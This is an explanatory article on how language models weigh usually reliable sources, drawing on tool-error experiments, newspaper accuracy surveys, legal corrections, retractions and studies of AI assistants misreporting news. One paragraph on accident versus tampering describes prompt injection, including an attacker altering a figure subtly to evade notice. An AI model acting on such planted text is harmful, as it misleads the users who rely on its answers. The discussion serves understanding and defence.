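# How language models should weigh highly reliable sources that occasionally fail catastrophically

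## The problem of a source that is almost always right

Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, draw many of their answers from material they have just read, including news reports, reference works, databases and the output of other programs. Most of it is correct, but occasionally a figure is so wrong that acting on it does far more harm than an ordinary error would. Models increasingly act on what they read, often with nobody watching each step, so it matters how much they rely on a source that has nearly always been right and when they check it.

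*When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford, 2026) describes a run in which an AI agent, a language model that works through a task by calling other programs, had to total the revenue in a set of records. The researchers deliberately introduced a fault that also happens by accident. The program that fetched the records returned only half of the rows, in the normal format and with no error message. A wrong output of this kind is called a silent error. The agent correctly added the rows it received, which were genuine, and reported "total revenue across all rows: 32000.00". Programs that read files hardly ever lose half of one, so the agent's failure to count the rows was partly excusable. But the correct total was $48,750, and the agent had confidently given whoever received the answer a figure that was a third too low.

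### How outside information reaches a model

A language model takes in text and produces text. It can read only what some program places in its input, which researchers call the context.

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) is a common arrangement in which software fetches documents relevant to a question and adds them to the model's input. *The Effectiveness of a Custom AI Chatbot for Type 2 Diabetes Mellitus* describes the usual three steps. Software first indexes the reference documents by converting passages into embeddings, lists of numbers that represent their meaning. It then finds the passages closest in meaning to the question. Finally, the model writes an answer using the question and those passages. *Generative AI in Medicine and Healthcare* gives an example in which a clinician asks about a patient and the system fetches clinical guidelines and health records from "a trusted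 database". RAG makes the model less likely to invent things, but the accuracy of its answers depends heavily on the database.

A language model acting as an agent fetches its own information by writing a tool call, a short piece of text that names a program and the inputs to give it. The software around the model runs that program and adds the result to the context. *AI Agent Systems* (2026) lists web search, calculators, code execution and database queries as typical tools. The result may contain little information. In the experiments in *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* (Yang, Song and colleagues, 2026), a web search returned up to five results, each with a title, an address and some text. A sub-agent, a second language model to which the first delegates work, returned only a five-sentence summary of a document, so the first model could not check the summary against the original.

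A good deal can go wrong between a correct record and the model's context, as when half of the revenue records were lost. Some outputs are too long to paste in whole. The geochemistry simulator in *Same Simulation, Different Evidence* (2026) writes reports of up to 846,800 characters, and the surrounding software must either cut such a report short or save it to a file for the agent to search. The agent may also ask for the wrong thing, in which case a tool can work perfectly and still answer the wrong question. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (2026) tested this by slipping one wrong but validly formatted input into an agent's first tool call. Of 516 runs that had come out right without the change, 286 came out wrong with it. For the model's purposes, "the source" is therefore the whole path from the original record to the text in its context.

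How a wrong number reaches a model can also affect whether the model repeats it. Yang's team gave six models the same wrong numbers in three ways. When a number came from a code-running tool the model had called, it appeared in the final answer 40.2% of the time, compared with 1.8% when the user's message simply stated it and 3.8% when it appeared under a heading marked "Context". For web search results, the three rates were much closer, between 75% and 83%. The comparison is imperfect because the models had no tool to call in the other two conditions. Still, one plausible reading is that models recalculate a number from a user but treat a number from a code-running tool as a calculation already done.

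### Memory and knowledge conflict

A model also has its own memory, which is what it absorbed in training and can use to answer without documents. *Memory vs. Context?* (Fouilhé, Asher and Muller, 2026) gives the example of "The capital of Hungary is", which a model will probably continue with "Budapest". Researchers call this memory parametric knowledge because it is stored in the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts.

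Researchers distinguish three kinds of knowledge conflict. A context-memory conflict is a contradiction between a document and the model's memory, and an inter-context conflict is a contradiction between two documents. An intra-memory conflict is an inconsistency within the model's memory, which shows up when the model answers the same question differently after a change of wording. This third kind matters here mainly because it shows that memory is an imperfect standard for judging a document.

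Sources can conflict without any of them being mistaken. *Conflicts in Texts* (2025) identifies updated information as a common cause of conflict between context and memory. *Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts* (2026) sorts disagreements between passages into six types, only one of which is misinformation. Two passages may each have been true at a different date, or one may name a city and the other the country it is in.

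Fouilhé and colleagues give a good example of a conflict in which a model should trust a document over its memory. Argentina's men were football world champions from 2022 until Spain beat them in the 2026 final, and a model trained before that match should accept a report of the result. In Yang's experiments, all 14 models could identify Laika as the first animal to orbit the Earth, yet after reading search results that the researchers had altered, several answered "Albert II", a monkey who reached space in 1949 but did not orbit. In both cases a fluent document contradicts a firm memory, and a model that always trusts the same one will get one of the cases wrong.

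Researchers have still pursued both rules. *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models* (2025) contrasts work that tries to make models rely exclusively on the context with work that treats the context as possibly misleading. Jeripity Venkata (2026) points out in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* that the task sometimes determines which source a model should follow. A model asked to answer from a given document should give the document's claim, even if it is false, but a model asked to answer from its own knowledge should rely on that knowledge instead. The choice is hard when the user just wants the truth.

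Models shouldn't simply ignore outside sources, because accurate ones help a great deal. In *Don't Blindly Trust It*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) ran the same agents on the same questions with faithful evidence, with misleading evidence and with none. One small model, Qwen2.5-7B, scored 44.8 out of 100 for word overlap with the correct answers when the evidence was faithful, 22.3 with no evidence, and 4.7 when its searches kept returning paragraphs from the wrong pages. These scores imply that if the evidence were faithful for 44% of the questions and misleading for the rest, the agent would do about as well as with no evidence, and that it would do better if the faithful share were higher. Any source that people call reliable is right far more often than that. If every question mattered equally and every wrong answer were equally bad, a model would do best to believe its sources.

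A model also can't check many figures against memory. The agent that totalled the revenue had never seen those records in training, so its total, which was too low, didn't conflict with anything it had learned.

### Why an error count is not enough

Reliability is the share of a source's reports, of a given kind, that are correct. A source can be more reliable for one kind of report than for another. ranaroussi's *Price Repair*, the documentation for a program that downloads share prices from Yahoo and corrects errors in them, describes the American data as apparently perfect. Most of the dividend errors its author has seen were on the London Stock Exchange, where Yahoo sometimes confuses pounds with pence, making the figure wrong by a factor of 100. One London share's dividend was listed as 5,150 instead of 51.5. Share-price records usually adjust past prices for dividends, so this error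 turned a closing price of 819 into minus 4,331. A single reliability figure for "Yahoo's market data" would be too low for the American data and too high for the London data.

Reliability also doesn't measure the size of a source's errors. Suppose source A errs in 1% of its figures, each time by 2%, while source B errs in 0.1% of its figures, each time reporting 100 times the true value. B errs one-tenth as often as A, but its average relative error (the gap between the reported and true values, divided by the true value) is about 500 times larger. A's average is 0.01 × 0.02 = 0.0002. Each of B's errors overshoots by 99 times the true value, so its average is 0.001 × 99 = 0.099.

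That result depends on the direction of the mistake. A figure 100 times too small is off by only 0.99 of the true value, and if all of B's errors were like that, its average error would be 0.00099, about five times A's. Real sources err in both directions (*Price Repair* also includes a dividend recorded at a hundredth of its value), and with an even split B's average error is about 250 times A's. No single measure of error size is correct here, because the harm from acting on the figure matters most, and that harm can depend on the size of the error in different ways.

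| What a wrong figure costs | Source A, average per figure | Source B (errors too high), average per figure | Worse source |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same amount, whatever its size | 0.01 | 0.001 | A, by 10 times |
| An amount proportional to the relative error | 0.0002 | 0.099 | B, by about 500 times |
| An amount proportional to its square | 0.000004 | 9.8 | B, by about 2.5 million times |

The top row applies to a clerk who must reissue an invoice after any mistake, large or small. The error count ranks the two sources correctly only in that row. The bottom row applies to activities in which large mistakes do disproportionate damage, such as when a trade is big enough to bankrupt the trader.

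A catastrophic error is a rare error large enough that acting on it does far more harm than an ordinary mistake. Whether an error is catastrophic depends on how the figure is used as well as on the figure itself. A dividend 100 times too large does little harm in a quiz answer but a lot in a program that buys shares. In one case, a trading bot tried to send a stranger 52,439 units of a cryptocurrency and sent about 52,439,000, worth roughly $250,000 on paper. Finance Magnates, in *AI Crypto Bot “Accidentally” Drops 52 Million Memecoin, Flooding an X Wallet*, attributed this to a coding error, so a bad source was not the cause, but an agent that trusted a bad source could lose money in the same way.

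None of B's figures is off by its average error of 10%. Out of a thousand, on average 999 are exactly right and one is wrong by a factor of a hundred. Adjusting every figure slightly towards caution might be sensible with a source that is always slightly off, but here it would make the 999 correct figures wrong and barely improve the other one. The model has to find the bad figure or accept the risk of using it. If someone checks the figures, a hundredfold error is often easy to spot, and much easier than one of A's 2% errors.

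### Belief and checking

A model is calibrated when its stated confidence matches how often it is right. A model that gave 99.9% confidence to each of B's figures would be perfectly calibrated over the whole set, but it would also be 99.9% confident in the absurd one. Calibration describes a set of judgements, so a model can be calibrated without being able to tell which judgement is wrong.

To do better, the model has to consider the particular figure as well as the source. Someone who knows that companies normally pay out a few percent of their share price in a year would have thought a dividend of nearly seven times the price extremely unlikely before Yahoo reported one. The prior is the probability a model gives an answer before seeing the source's report. Even when a model doesn't remember the exact figure, it usually has a rough prior about what is possible and what is usual.

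Probabilities close to 100% are awkward to compare as percentages, and much of the theory uses log-odds instead. The log-odds of a claim are the logarithm of the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false, or log(p / (1 − p)). With natural logarithms, 50% has log-odds of 0, 99% of about 4.6 and 99.9% of about 6.9. The step from 99% to 99.9% is less than one percentage point, but in log-odds it is as large as the step from 50% to 91%. That seems right, since going from 99% to 99.9% cuts the error rate to a tenth.

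A model using a source like B has to decide how much to believe a report, given the source's reliability and the model's own prior, and whether to check the report before acting. The decision to check also depends on the consequences of a mistake and how long the check takes. A figure that is 99.9% likely to be right may be worth checking if a mistake would ruin someone and the check takes a second, while there may be no reason to check one that is only 60% likely to be right if nothing depends on it.

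### Accident and tampering

All of this assumes that the source fails by accident, but sources also fail because someone wants them to. In prompt injection, an attacker plants text where a model will read it, to give the model false information or instructions. A check against accidental errors may also help against attacks, but the reasoning differs. A mix-up of pounds and pence doesn't change in response to the test that catches it, and its frequency last year is some guide to its frequency this year. An attacker can leave a source accurate for years, wait until a great deal depends on one figure, and then alter it by 3% because a factor of 100 would attract attention, so a clean record is weak protection against an attack. The problem of a source that is almost always right is mainly about accidental failures.

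Researchers have to plant the errors they study, which somewhat blurs the distinction between accidental and deliberate errors. Yang's team had a language model rewrite search results so that the wrong answers fitted into the surrounding text more smoothly than most accidental errors would. Kaynar and colleagues used locked databases and truncated reads, which are closer to everyday failures. Planted errors can show how a model responds to a wrong figure, but not how often it will encounter one, which depends on the sources it reads.

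## How often trusted sources are wrong, and how seriously

Researchers have counted newspaper errors since the 1930s. In 1936 Mitchell Charnley of the University of Minnesota clipped 1,000 items from three Minneapolis dailies, posted them to people named in them, and asked what was wrong. He received 591 replies, which reported errors in 46% of the stories. Later researchers mostly copied his method and got similar results. Charles Brown's 1965 survey of Oklahoma weeklies found errors in 41% of stories, and five more American surveys between 1967 and 1999 found them in between 47% and 60%. Jonathan Stray reproduces these figures from Scott Maier's 2005 survey, which is by far the largest. Maier took 4,800 articles from 14 American newspapers and received 3,287 replies. The people quoted found errors in 61% of the stories, and factual errors, such as a wrong name or date, in 48%. The other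 errors were subjective, meaning that the facts were right but the story exaggerated or left out something essential.

*News Accuracy in Switzerland and Italy* (Porlezza, Maier and Russ-Mohl, 2012) repeated the survey with 1,000 articles from each country. Swiss sources found factual errors in 60% of stories and Italian sources in 52%, but only 15% of the Italians replied, so their figure is rough at best. The Swiss papers may be no less accurate than the American ones, because Swiss sources may have been more willing to report trivial errors. They trusted their newspapers more than American sources did and rated the errors they found as less serious.

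### What one flawed story in two means

A newspaper with an error in every other story can still be highly reliable on individual facts, because each story states many of them. A language model usually needs only one of those facts. In ten of the American papers, sources found 2,615 factual errors in about 2,500 stories, or roughly one per story. If a story states 50 checkable facts, which is a plausible guess, about 98% of them are correct.

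Most of the errors were also small. The researchers asked sources to rate each error from 1 (minor) to 7 (major), and factual errors averaged 2.8 in the United States and 2.5 in Switzerland.

| Kind of error | Share of US stories | Average severity, US | Share of Swiss stories | Average severity, Swiss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misquotation | 21.0% | 3.0 | 26.5% | 2.5 |
| Wrong headline | 14.7% | 3.1 | 26.6% | 2.4 |
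| Wrong number | 12.9% | 2.8 | 12.4% | 2.6 |
| Misspelling | 10.0% | 1.9 | 12.9% | 1.7 |
| Wrong name | 3.4% | 3.1 | 8.0% | 3.6 |
| Wrong location | 2.7% | 2.9 | 3.1% | 3.3 |
| Essential information missing | 27.9% | 3.0 | 34.5% | 2.7 |

These ratings measure how much an error bothered the person in the story, which may have little to do with how much it could harm someone who acts on it. Among factual errors, wrong names bothered Swiss sources most, and wrong numbers bothered them much less. But a wrong number would do far more harm if a program bought shares based on the article. Averaging the ratings also hides any rare disasters.

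### What the surveys overstate and what they miss

The method assumes that the person quoted is right, and reporters often disagree. *Newspaper Errors* (Tillinghast, 1982) reports what happened when reporters at two San Jose newspapers were shown the errors that sources claimed to have found in their stories. The reporters disputed 78% of the claims. They accepted 46% of the claimed factual errors but only 5% of the subjective ones, among which Tillinghast counted misquotations. Many of these "errors" were probably differences of opinion about what mattered in the story.

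Reporters have reasons to deny mistakes. Those over 35 accepted 40% of the claims against them, compared with 14% for younger colleagues, and it seems unlikely that sources were so much fairer to older reporters. Tillinghast concluded that even reporters admitted to mistakes in two stories out of ten, but this seems to confuse a share of the claims with a share of the stories. The reporters accepted about 44 errors in 270 stories, so at most 16% of the stories contained an error that both sides recognised, while sources found errors in 47%. The true share of stories with an error that sources noticed is probably between these two figures.

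Sources also miss errors. A mayor quoted in an article about a flood will notice a mistake in her own title but may not know whether the rainfall figure is right. The Swiss and Italian research excluded news agency stories, and the American surveys covered only newspapers, so neither set of results applies directly to the websites and broadcasters that models also read. Surveys also cannot reach people a reporter has invented, so they can rarely detect fabrication, the most serious failure a newspaper can have.

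Checking stories against records avoids some of these problems. Porlezza and colleagues describe a 2009 Irish study whose researchers checked 54 newspaper items themselves and found at least one error in 29 (54%). That rate is close to what sources report in surveys elsewhere, which mildly supports the surveys, although the sample is small.

Newer measurements of this kind are hard to find. The Swiss and Italian researchers sent their questionnaires in 2008, and most later figures concern what readers believe. According to the Pew Research Center (2025), 48% of Republicans and people leaning Republican said in August 2025 that they often or extremely often came across news they thought was inaccurate, compared with 38% of Democrats and people leaning Democratic. These figures do not measure how often news is wrong, and the survey cannot show whether the gap comes from different reading habits,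 different standards or distrust.

### Why published corrections undercount errors

Published corrections are easy to count, but they understate how often newspapers are wrong. Slate reports that Maier looked for corrections to the 1,220 stories from ten newspapers in which sources had found factual errors. The papers had corrected 23 of them, just under 2%. No paper had corrected more than 4.2% of its flawed stories.

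A mistake becomes a published correction only if someone notices it, tells the newspaper and persuades an editor to act. Newspapers never hear of most errors. Only 130 sources said they had asked for a correction, about one for every nine flawed stories, and their requests led to four corrections. Newswatch's *Almost 98 per cent of errors in US newspapers go uncorrected* (2007) reports Maier's suggested explanations, which include sources not knowing whom to contact and editors being reluctant to admit a mistake in public. Some editors may also have disagreed that there was an error, as Tillinghast's reporters often did. Most of the errors were things like a wrong age or job title, so an editor could reasonably have thought some of them not worth the space.

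The number of corrections also depends on how hard a newspaper looks for mistakes. The *New York Times* published about one correction a day in 1982 and nine a day in 2004. By then it was inviting complaints by email and on a free telephone line, which could explain the increase even if its reporting was no less accurate. A model that treated fewer corrections as a sign of reliability would risk trusting careless newspapers most.

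Fact-checkers, whose job is accuracy, also publish corrections unevenly. In *Beyond compliance*, Brautović, Grkeš Tošović and John (2026) collected 1,555 corrections that members of a European fact-checking network had published since 2013. The network requires its 62 members to correct every known mistake apart from typographical and grammatical ones, yet 19 published no corrections between January 2024 and mid-October 2025. The median member published fewer than one correction per hundred fact-checks, and members that produced more fact-checks did not correct a larger share of them. Some organisations may make almost no mistakes, but differences in editorial habits more likely explain most of the variation.

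The researchers then read a random sample of 299 recent corrections. In 57%, the fact-checker updated a fact without changing the conclusion, and another 21% dealt with spelling or style. But 56 corrections, or 19%, changed the verdict or the method behind it. A reader who only wanted to know whether a claim was true would have got the wrong answer from many of those 56 fact-checks.

Corrections can also come late. Fact-checkers made 37% of the sampled changes within a day, but 26% took a week or longer, and some took several months. A model that fetched one of those pages before the correction would have read the mistake with no warning, and a copy saved then might never receive the correction.

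### Small errors and catastrophic ones

A newspaper's corrections show what kinds of errors it makes, but they are a poor guide to how often it makes them. *An Empirical Analysis of Factual Errors in Human-Written Text* (Iwamoto, Omura and Ishihara, 2026) classifies 234 corrections that the Japanese business newspaper *Nikkei* published between 2020 and 2023. Of the errors corrected, 121 were wrong words, 79 were wrong numbers, 30 affected a whole phrase and four were grammatical.

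Many of the wrong numbers were fairly close to the right ones. In 29 cases the wrong figure had the same number of digits as the right one, as when the newspaper gave a company's capital as 30 million yen instead of 35 million. Another 24 were wrong dates. But 15 errors changed the number of digits, and 11 involved a wrong unit or period. One article reported 2 tons instead of 20,000 by leaving out one character, since Japanese writes 20,000 as a 2 followed by a single character meaning "ten thousand". Another article had "per barrel" instead of "per gallon", which made the figure wrong by a factor of 42 because an oil barrel holds 42 American gallons.

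These 26 errors of scale or unit make up 11% of the corrections. Their share of all *Nikkei*'s errors may be lower, since editors presumably correct a 10,000-fold mistake more readily than a slightly wrong figure. The chance that a particular figure is wrong can't be calculated from the corrections, because nobody counted the correct figures.

A wrong word can do as much damage as a wrong number. One article gave a youth employment rate where it meant the unemployment rate, which reverses the meaning. Another said a regulator had "imposed sanctions on Deloitte", when the regulator had in fact criticised KPMG, a rival accounting firm. An investor who sold Deloitte's bonds because of that article, or a bank that cut off its credit, would have acted on a false report that contained no odd-looking figures to alert them.

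The corrections also reveal *Nikkei*'s error pattern, meaning how its errors are distributed over the possible wrong answers. Iwamoto and colleagues compared this pattern with 620 wrong answers from two collections of language models' mistakes. A changed number of digits, a wrong unit or a mix-up between Japanese characters that sound alike was involved in 49 of the newspaper's 234 corrections, but in only one of the models' 620 wrong answers. The models' wrong numbers usually had the right number of digits, and their wrong names were usually of the right type, such as another former prime minister. The comparison is rough, because researchers had deliberately induced many of the models' mistakes and the questions covered different subjects. Still, people typing on keyboards seem to make some errors that language models hardly ever make, and a test designed around models' mistakes may overlook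 them.

Some failures at respected outlets have been much worse than typos. In December 2018 the German news magazine *Der Spiegel* revealed that Claas Relotius, one of its prize-winning reporters, had invented people, scenes and quotations in many of his articles. The magazine had a large fact-checking department, but it worked mainly from documents and generally did not contact the people he described. Juan Moreno, who shared a byline with Relotius on a story about an American border militia, became suspicious and tracked down two men Relotius had quoted at length. Both said they had never met him. For an earlier article about Fergus Falls, a small town in Minnesota, Relotius had made up a sign telling Mexicans to keep out, which one phone call to the town hall would have exposed.

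The *New York Times* had a similar scandal in 2003, when it found problems in at least 36 of the 73 articles that its reporter Jayson Blair had written over about six months. He had copied from other newspapers, invented details and pretended to report from places he had not visited. Travel receipts or complaints from the people in his stories could have exposed him much sooner. Blair described tobacco fields and cattle pastures around the West Virginia home of a soldier captured in Iraq. Her family could see from the porch that there were none, but they did not complain to the newspaper. Maier's figures suggest that people usually do not report errors in stories about them.

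The most famous newspaper blunder was an honest mistake. In 1948 the *Chicago Daily Tribune* announced that Thomas Dewey had defeated President Harry Truman, but Truman won. The newspaper printed its early edition before most of the votes were in, and waiting for the count would have prevented the error. As the Canadian Journalism Foundation recalls, almost everyone had expected Truman to lose. Readers who judged the headline by how likely it seemed would therefore have had no reason to doubt it.

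In all three cases, exposing the error required information from outside the article. A consistency check, which tests a report against itself, simple arithmetic or well-known limits, might have caught *Nikkei*'s 2 tons if the article was about something large. It probably wouldn't have caught a plausible election result or an invented sign. Relotius and Blair are also examples of shared failure, in which a single fault, here a dishonest reporter, makes many reports wrong. Discovering one invented story should therefore greatly reduce a reader's trust in the same reporter's other work.

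None of these surveys or corrections studies gives a rate for catastrophic errors. The nearest figure comes from the Irish study, in which 3.4% of the 134 sources who replied (four or five people) rated the errors they had found as serious or very serious. Again, they were judging how serious the errors were for themselves, and could not have known what readers would do with them.

Catastrophic errors are so rare that their rate is hard to measure, even with a fixed definition. Stray proposes that a newspaper check about 60 of its 1,000 stories each month, which would track ordinary errors reasonably well. But if one story in 10,000 contained a catastrophic error, a newspaper checking 60 a month would take nearly 14 years, on average, to find one.

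### Official texts and retracted science

Laws and technical standards seem safer than news, because their drafters have more time and publish official corrections. These corrections help a model only if its copy of the text includes them. *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data* (Gracia, 2026) tested this for European Union laws by searching for the corrected passages in EurlexResources, a collection of legal texts used to train language models. The search could distinguish the wrong version from the right one in 2,082 cases, and in 1,989 of them (95.5%) the collection still had the wrong version.

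Gracia examined only passages that already had an official correction, so the 95.5% figure is not an error rate for EU law as a whole. For these passages, a figure near 100% was to be expected, since EurlexResources stores laws as first published and seems to contain no correction notices. The seriousness of the errors is more informative. In a random sample of 100, 46 changed the meaning, a figure, a reference to another provision, the responsible authority or the range of cases covered. Excluding the last category, which is the most debatable, leaves 20. For example, the French text of a directive on working time in road transport originally required employers to keep records for at least one year instead of two. An Italian text applied a rule to companies with an average of 500 employees instead of more than 500.

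Both versions of the road transport rule look sensible, so common sense would not reveal which one is wrong. Looking up the original law would not help either, because the error comes from there. A firm that asked a model how long to keep its records could throw them away a year too early, even if the model quoted the official text exactly.

The same thing happens with the technical standards computers follow to communicate over the internet. Gracia searched a large sample of web pages for 2,321 errors that the standards' publisher had confirmed, and found 60 of them still in circulation. One standard allowed a program to begin a connection with a "larger" window (the amount of data it may send before waiting for a reply) where the corrected text has "smaller". Another gave the code for a message option as 51 instead of 53. A programmer, or a model writing code, could copy either error without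 noticing it.

Gracia also asked five language models 59 questions whose answers depended on a serious correction, without giving them any documents. In 57% of answers, the models gave neither the original nor the corrected version. When they gave one, it was the wrong one 45% of the time, which is close to chance. When Gracia showed them both passages without labels, they chose the corrected one 53% of the time. With dates and a label identifying the correction, the four larger models chose it in 99–100% of cases, so the missing label seems to be most of the problem.

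These results warrant caution because an AI model did nearly all of the reading and classification, and a law student reviewed only some of the examples. Several planned quality checks also failed, and Gracia then changed or replaced the method. He discloses all this and also that he co-founded a company developing the measuring tool he used. He found no evidence that the models' wrong answers came from the collections he searched. The firmest finding is that the errors persist in those collections, since anyone can look up the passages.

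Journals retract their worst papers, withdrawing support for them but usually leaving them available to read. Retractions are rare. In December 2023, *Nature* reported that publishers had retracted more than 10,000 papers that year, a record, and that more than 0.2% of papers published in 2022 had been retracted. More than 8,000 of the 2023 retractions came from one publisher, Hindawi, after it discovered large-scale manipulation of peer review. Because of this shared failure, like the others, the average retraction rate for all of science is a poor estimate of the rate for either Hindawi's journals or the rest.

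A retraction rate of 0.2% also doesn't imply that 99.8% of papers are correct, because journals retract only papers that somebody has looked into, and many wrong papers are never investigated. A retracted paper may contain true results, since a plagiarised measurement, for example, can be accurate. Among the retracted papers that Gracia matched to a scientific training collection, the notices cited errors or unreliable results for 27%, plagiarism for 11% and duplicate publication for 10%. Only 7% of the notices mentioned falsified or fabricated data, but fake papers produced for sale and manipulated peer review accounted for another 22%, and nobody should rely on those papers either.

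Like the corrected laws, retracted papers stay in circulation. Gracia estimates that the peS2o collection includes about 12,200 of the 38,400 retracted papers he searched for. In a sample of 145, 79% had no mention of the retraction anywhere in the collection. Human researchers also keep citing retracted papers. Of 397 retracted papers, 212 were cited by at least one work published a year or more after the retraction. Some of these citations may be criticisms, but of the 24 that Gracia could confirm, none mentioned the retraction and 15 relied on the paper's results.

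### Errors added in relaying

Models and their users often read a summary of a report instead of the report, and each retelling is another chance for error. German researchers have studied this in newsrooms. A 2002 study of news agencies, cited by Porlezza and colleagues, found that the agencies generally handled press releases accurately and that most of the factual errors were already in the releases. In a 1999 study, Barbara Baerns found that about 90% of the news that agencies supplied was correct, but that newspapers reprinted the faulty items without correcting them. Ten newspapers could therefore agree on a false report because they had all copied it from the same agency.

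AI assistants seem to add more errors of their own. In a BBC study of February 2025, almost a fifth of the answers that cited BBC content introduced factual errors, according to the German broadcaster DW. Later that year, the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union, an association of public broadcasters, ran a larger study, *News Integrity in AI Assistants*. Journalists from 22 broadcasters in 18 countries put the same 30 news questions, in 14 languages, to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. They rated 2,709 answers and found at least one significant issue in 45%.

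News reports often overstated this finding by claiming that assistants misrepresent the news 45% of the time. The largest category was sourcing, with significant issues in 31% of answers, including answers that were correct but cited no source or linked to the wrong page. Gemini pushed the total up, with significant sourcing issues in 72% of its answers, compared with 24% for ChatGPT and 15% each for Copilot and Perplexity. Accuracy matters more to someone who wants to use a fact, and 20% of answers had significant accuracy issues, with little difference between the four assistants.

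Assistants made mistakes even with quotations, which they only have to copy. Of the 1,053 answers that included direct quotes, 12% had significant issues with them. In an answer about a strike by refuse collectors in Birmingham, Perplexity reworded a union leader's statement but kept the quotation marks. It also attributed two more quotes to a union and the city council that the journalists could not find anywhere. This resembles what Relotius did, though presumably without intent to deceive. Comparing the quotes with the cited BBC articles was enough to expose the errors.

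Reliability again depended heavily on the kind of question. Excluding sourcing problems, 47% of answers about the number of deaths in the 2025 Myanmar earthquake had a significant issue, compared with 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 football World Cup. The death toll had kept changing, and assistants mixed reports from different days. Many other errors also came from outdated information. Asked in May 2025 who the Pope was, ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini each gave at least one answer naming Francis, who had died in April. Copilot's answer contradicted itself by including the date of his death. Copilot also reported that a bird flu vaccine trial was under way in Oxford, based on a 2006 BBC article that may have been correct when it appeared. The assistants refused to answer only 17 of 3,113 questions.

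The study is an imperfect measure of relaying. Its questions included a request to use a particular broadcaster's material where possible. Most users wouldn't add this request, and it may have made sourcing harder. The journalists rating the answers worked for broadcasters that want more control over how AI companies use their work. They didn't rate a comparable set of human summaries, so it's unclear how many of the same faults they would have found in a hurried colleague's work. Still, these limits don't easily explain the basic factual errors.

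The answers also date from May and June 2025, a long time ago for this technology, and the assistants were already improving. Among answers to the BBC's own questions, the share with significant issues of any kind fell from 51% in December 2024 to 37% about six months later, and the share with significant accuracy issues fell from 31% to 25%. The comparison is loose, because the BBC had changed its method slightly and used some paid versions in the first round. In a press release, the EBU (2025) said it was looking for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis. Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) was still quoting the 45% figure in July 2026.

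Other organisations have run newer tests, though none repeats the EBU's. *AI chatbots may be better than search engines* (Huo, August 2026) reports on a test by the American broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, using false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia. The chatbots mostly debunked the stories and were less likely than search engines to repeat them uncritically, while the AI summaries that appear above search results did worse. These results are encouraging for well-known propaganda, but an accidental error in a respected newspaper is a different problem because a chatbot may have no published rebuttal to find.

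*Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, from the British charity Full Fact, tested something closer to everyday use. Fact-checkers asked leading chatbots the same questions every day for ten weeks and assessed their answers to 22 of them. Many answers were accurate, and no chatbot repeated the main false claims behind the more sensitive political questions. But chatbots sometimes made less obvious mistakes, such as giving an old figure as the current one or presenting a rule that applied in one part of the United Kingdom as if it applied everywhere. Such an answer can come from a source that is accurate about its own time and place, so checking the source's record for accuracy would not reveal the mistake.

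## Whether to defer to an authority or weigh its word

Much of what people know about history, science and politics comes from someone else's word, which philosophers call testimony. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony*, it is difficult to specify how people learn from it. Hardwig (1985) argued in *Epistemic Dependence* that nobody can do without it, because most of the relevant evidence takes long training to understand and "intellect is too small and life too short". He concluded that it is sometimes rational to refuse to think for oneself. Philosophers still disagree about what people should do with their own opinion once an expert has spoken.

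On the pre-emption view, the expert's verdict replaces the layperson's own reasons. Linda Zagzebski, who defends this view in her book *Epistemic Authority* (2012), compares it to stopping at a red light. A driver who accepts the law's authority may know that she is late, but she doesn't weigh that in deciding whether to stop. Zagzebski adapted the idea from Joseph Raz's work on political authority. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most political philosophers distinguish a state that people treat as an authority from one that really has authority over them, and a trusted source can likewise have a reputation it doesn't deserve.

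In Zagzebski's theory, a person should treat a source as an authority if she conscientiously judges that she is more likely to reach the truth by believing it than by working things out herself. According to a review of her book *Epistemic Authority* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Zagzebski counts even thermometers and GPS systems as authorities. The reason for believing an authority doesn't depend on what it reports. Someone who believes a thermometer when it shows 20 degrees would have the same reason to believe it if it showed 30.

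Lackey (2018), in *Experts and Peer Disagreement*, defends the total-evidence view, on which a layperson should weigh the expert's opinion as one piece of evidence along with everything else she knows. Lackey compares the layperson to a juror, who hears experts from both sides and must still reach a verdict. The expert's word can be such strong evidence that it practically settles the matter, so a layperson will nearly always agree with a good expert on this view too. The dispute is over whether the layperson's own reasons should count at all.

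### The track-record argument

Raz's main argument for pre-emption is that weighing makes people wrong more often. Suppose a layperson knows that an authority makes fewer mistakes than she does on some subject. She forms her own opinion first, then gives the authority's answer extra weight whenever the two differ. Her error rate falls to the authority's in the disagreements where the extra weight changes her mind, but it stays at her old, higher rate where she still follows her own opinion. Her overall error rate therefore remains above the authority's unless she always defers.

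Suppose an expert answers 1,000 yes-or-no questions and gets 99% right. A layperson answers the same questions and gets 60% right, and her mistakes are unrelated to the expert's.

| | Expert right | Expert wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Layperson right | 594 | 6 |
| Layperson wrong | 396 | 4 |

If she always adopts the expert's answer, she gets 990 of 1,000 questions right. She and the expert disagree on 402 questions. Suppose she overrules the expert on 67 of these because she feels sure of herself, but her confidence is unrelated to who is right. On average, she gains one correct answer and loses 66. Her score falls to 925, and she makes 75 mistakes instead of 10.

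Zagzebski also cites experiments in which people did worse than rats. Both had to predict whether a light would flash green or red, and it flashed green 75% of the time. The rats always chose green, so they were right 75% of the time. People chose green about 75% of the time, which would make them right about 62.5% of the time (0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25).

But the layperson in the example did worse because she weighed the evidence badly. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating on evidence, the odds in every disagreement are 66 to 1 in the expert's favour. Someone who weighed correctly would have accepted the expert's answer every time and also scored 990. Lackey argues, without the numbers, that people can always follow an expert without setting their own reasons aside, because the expert's word outweighs those reasons. Weighing correctly would also improve the layperson's calibration.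 She would be 99.3% confident when she and the expert agreed and 98.5% when they disagreed, which is how often the expert is right in each case. If she ignored her own opinion, she would be 99% confident in both cases.

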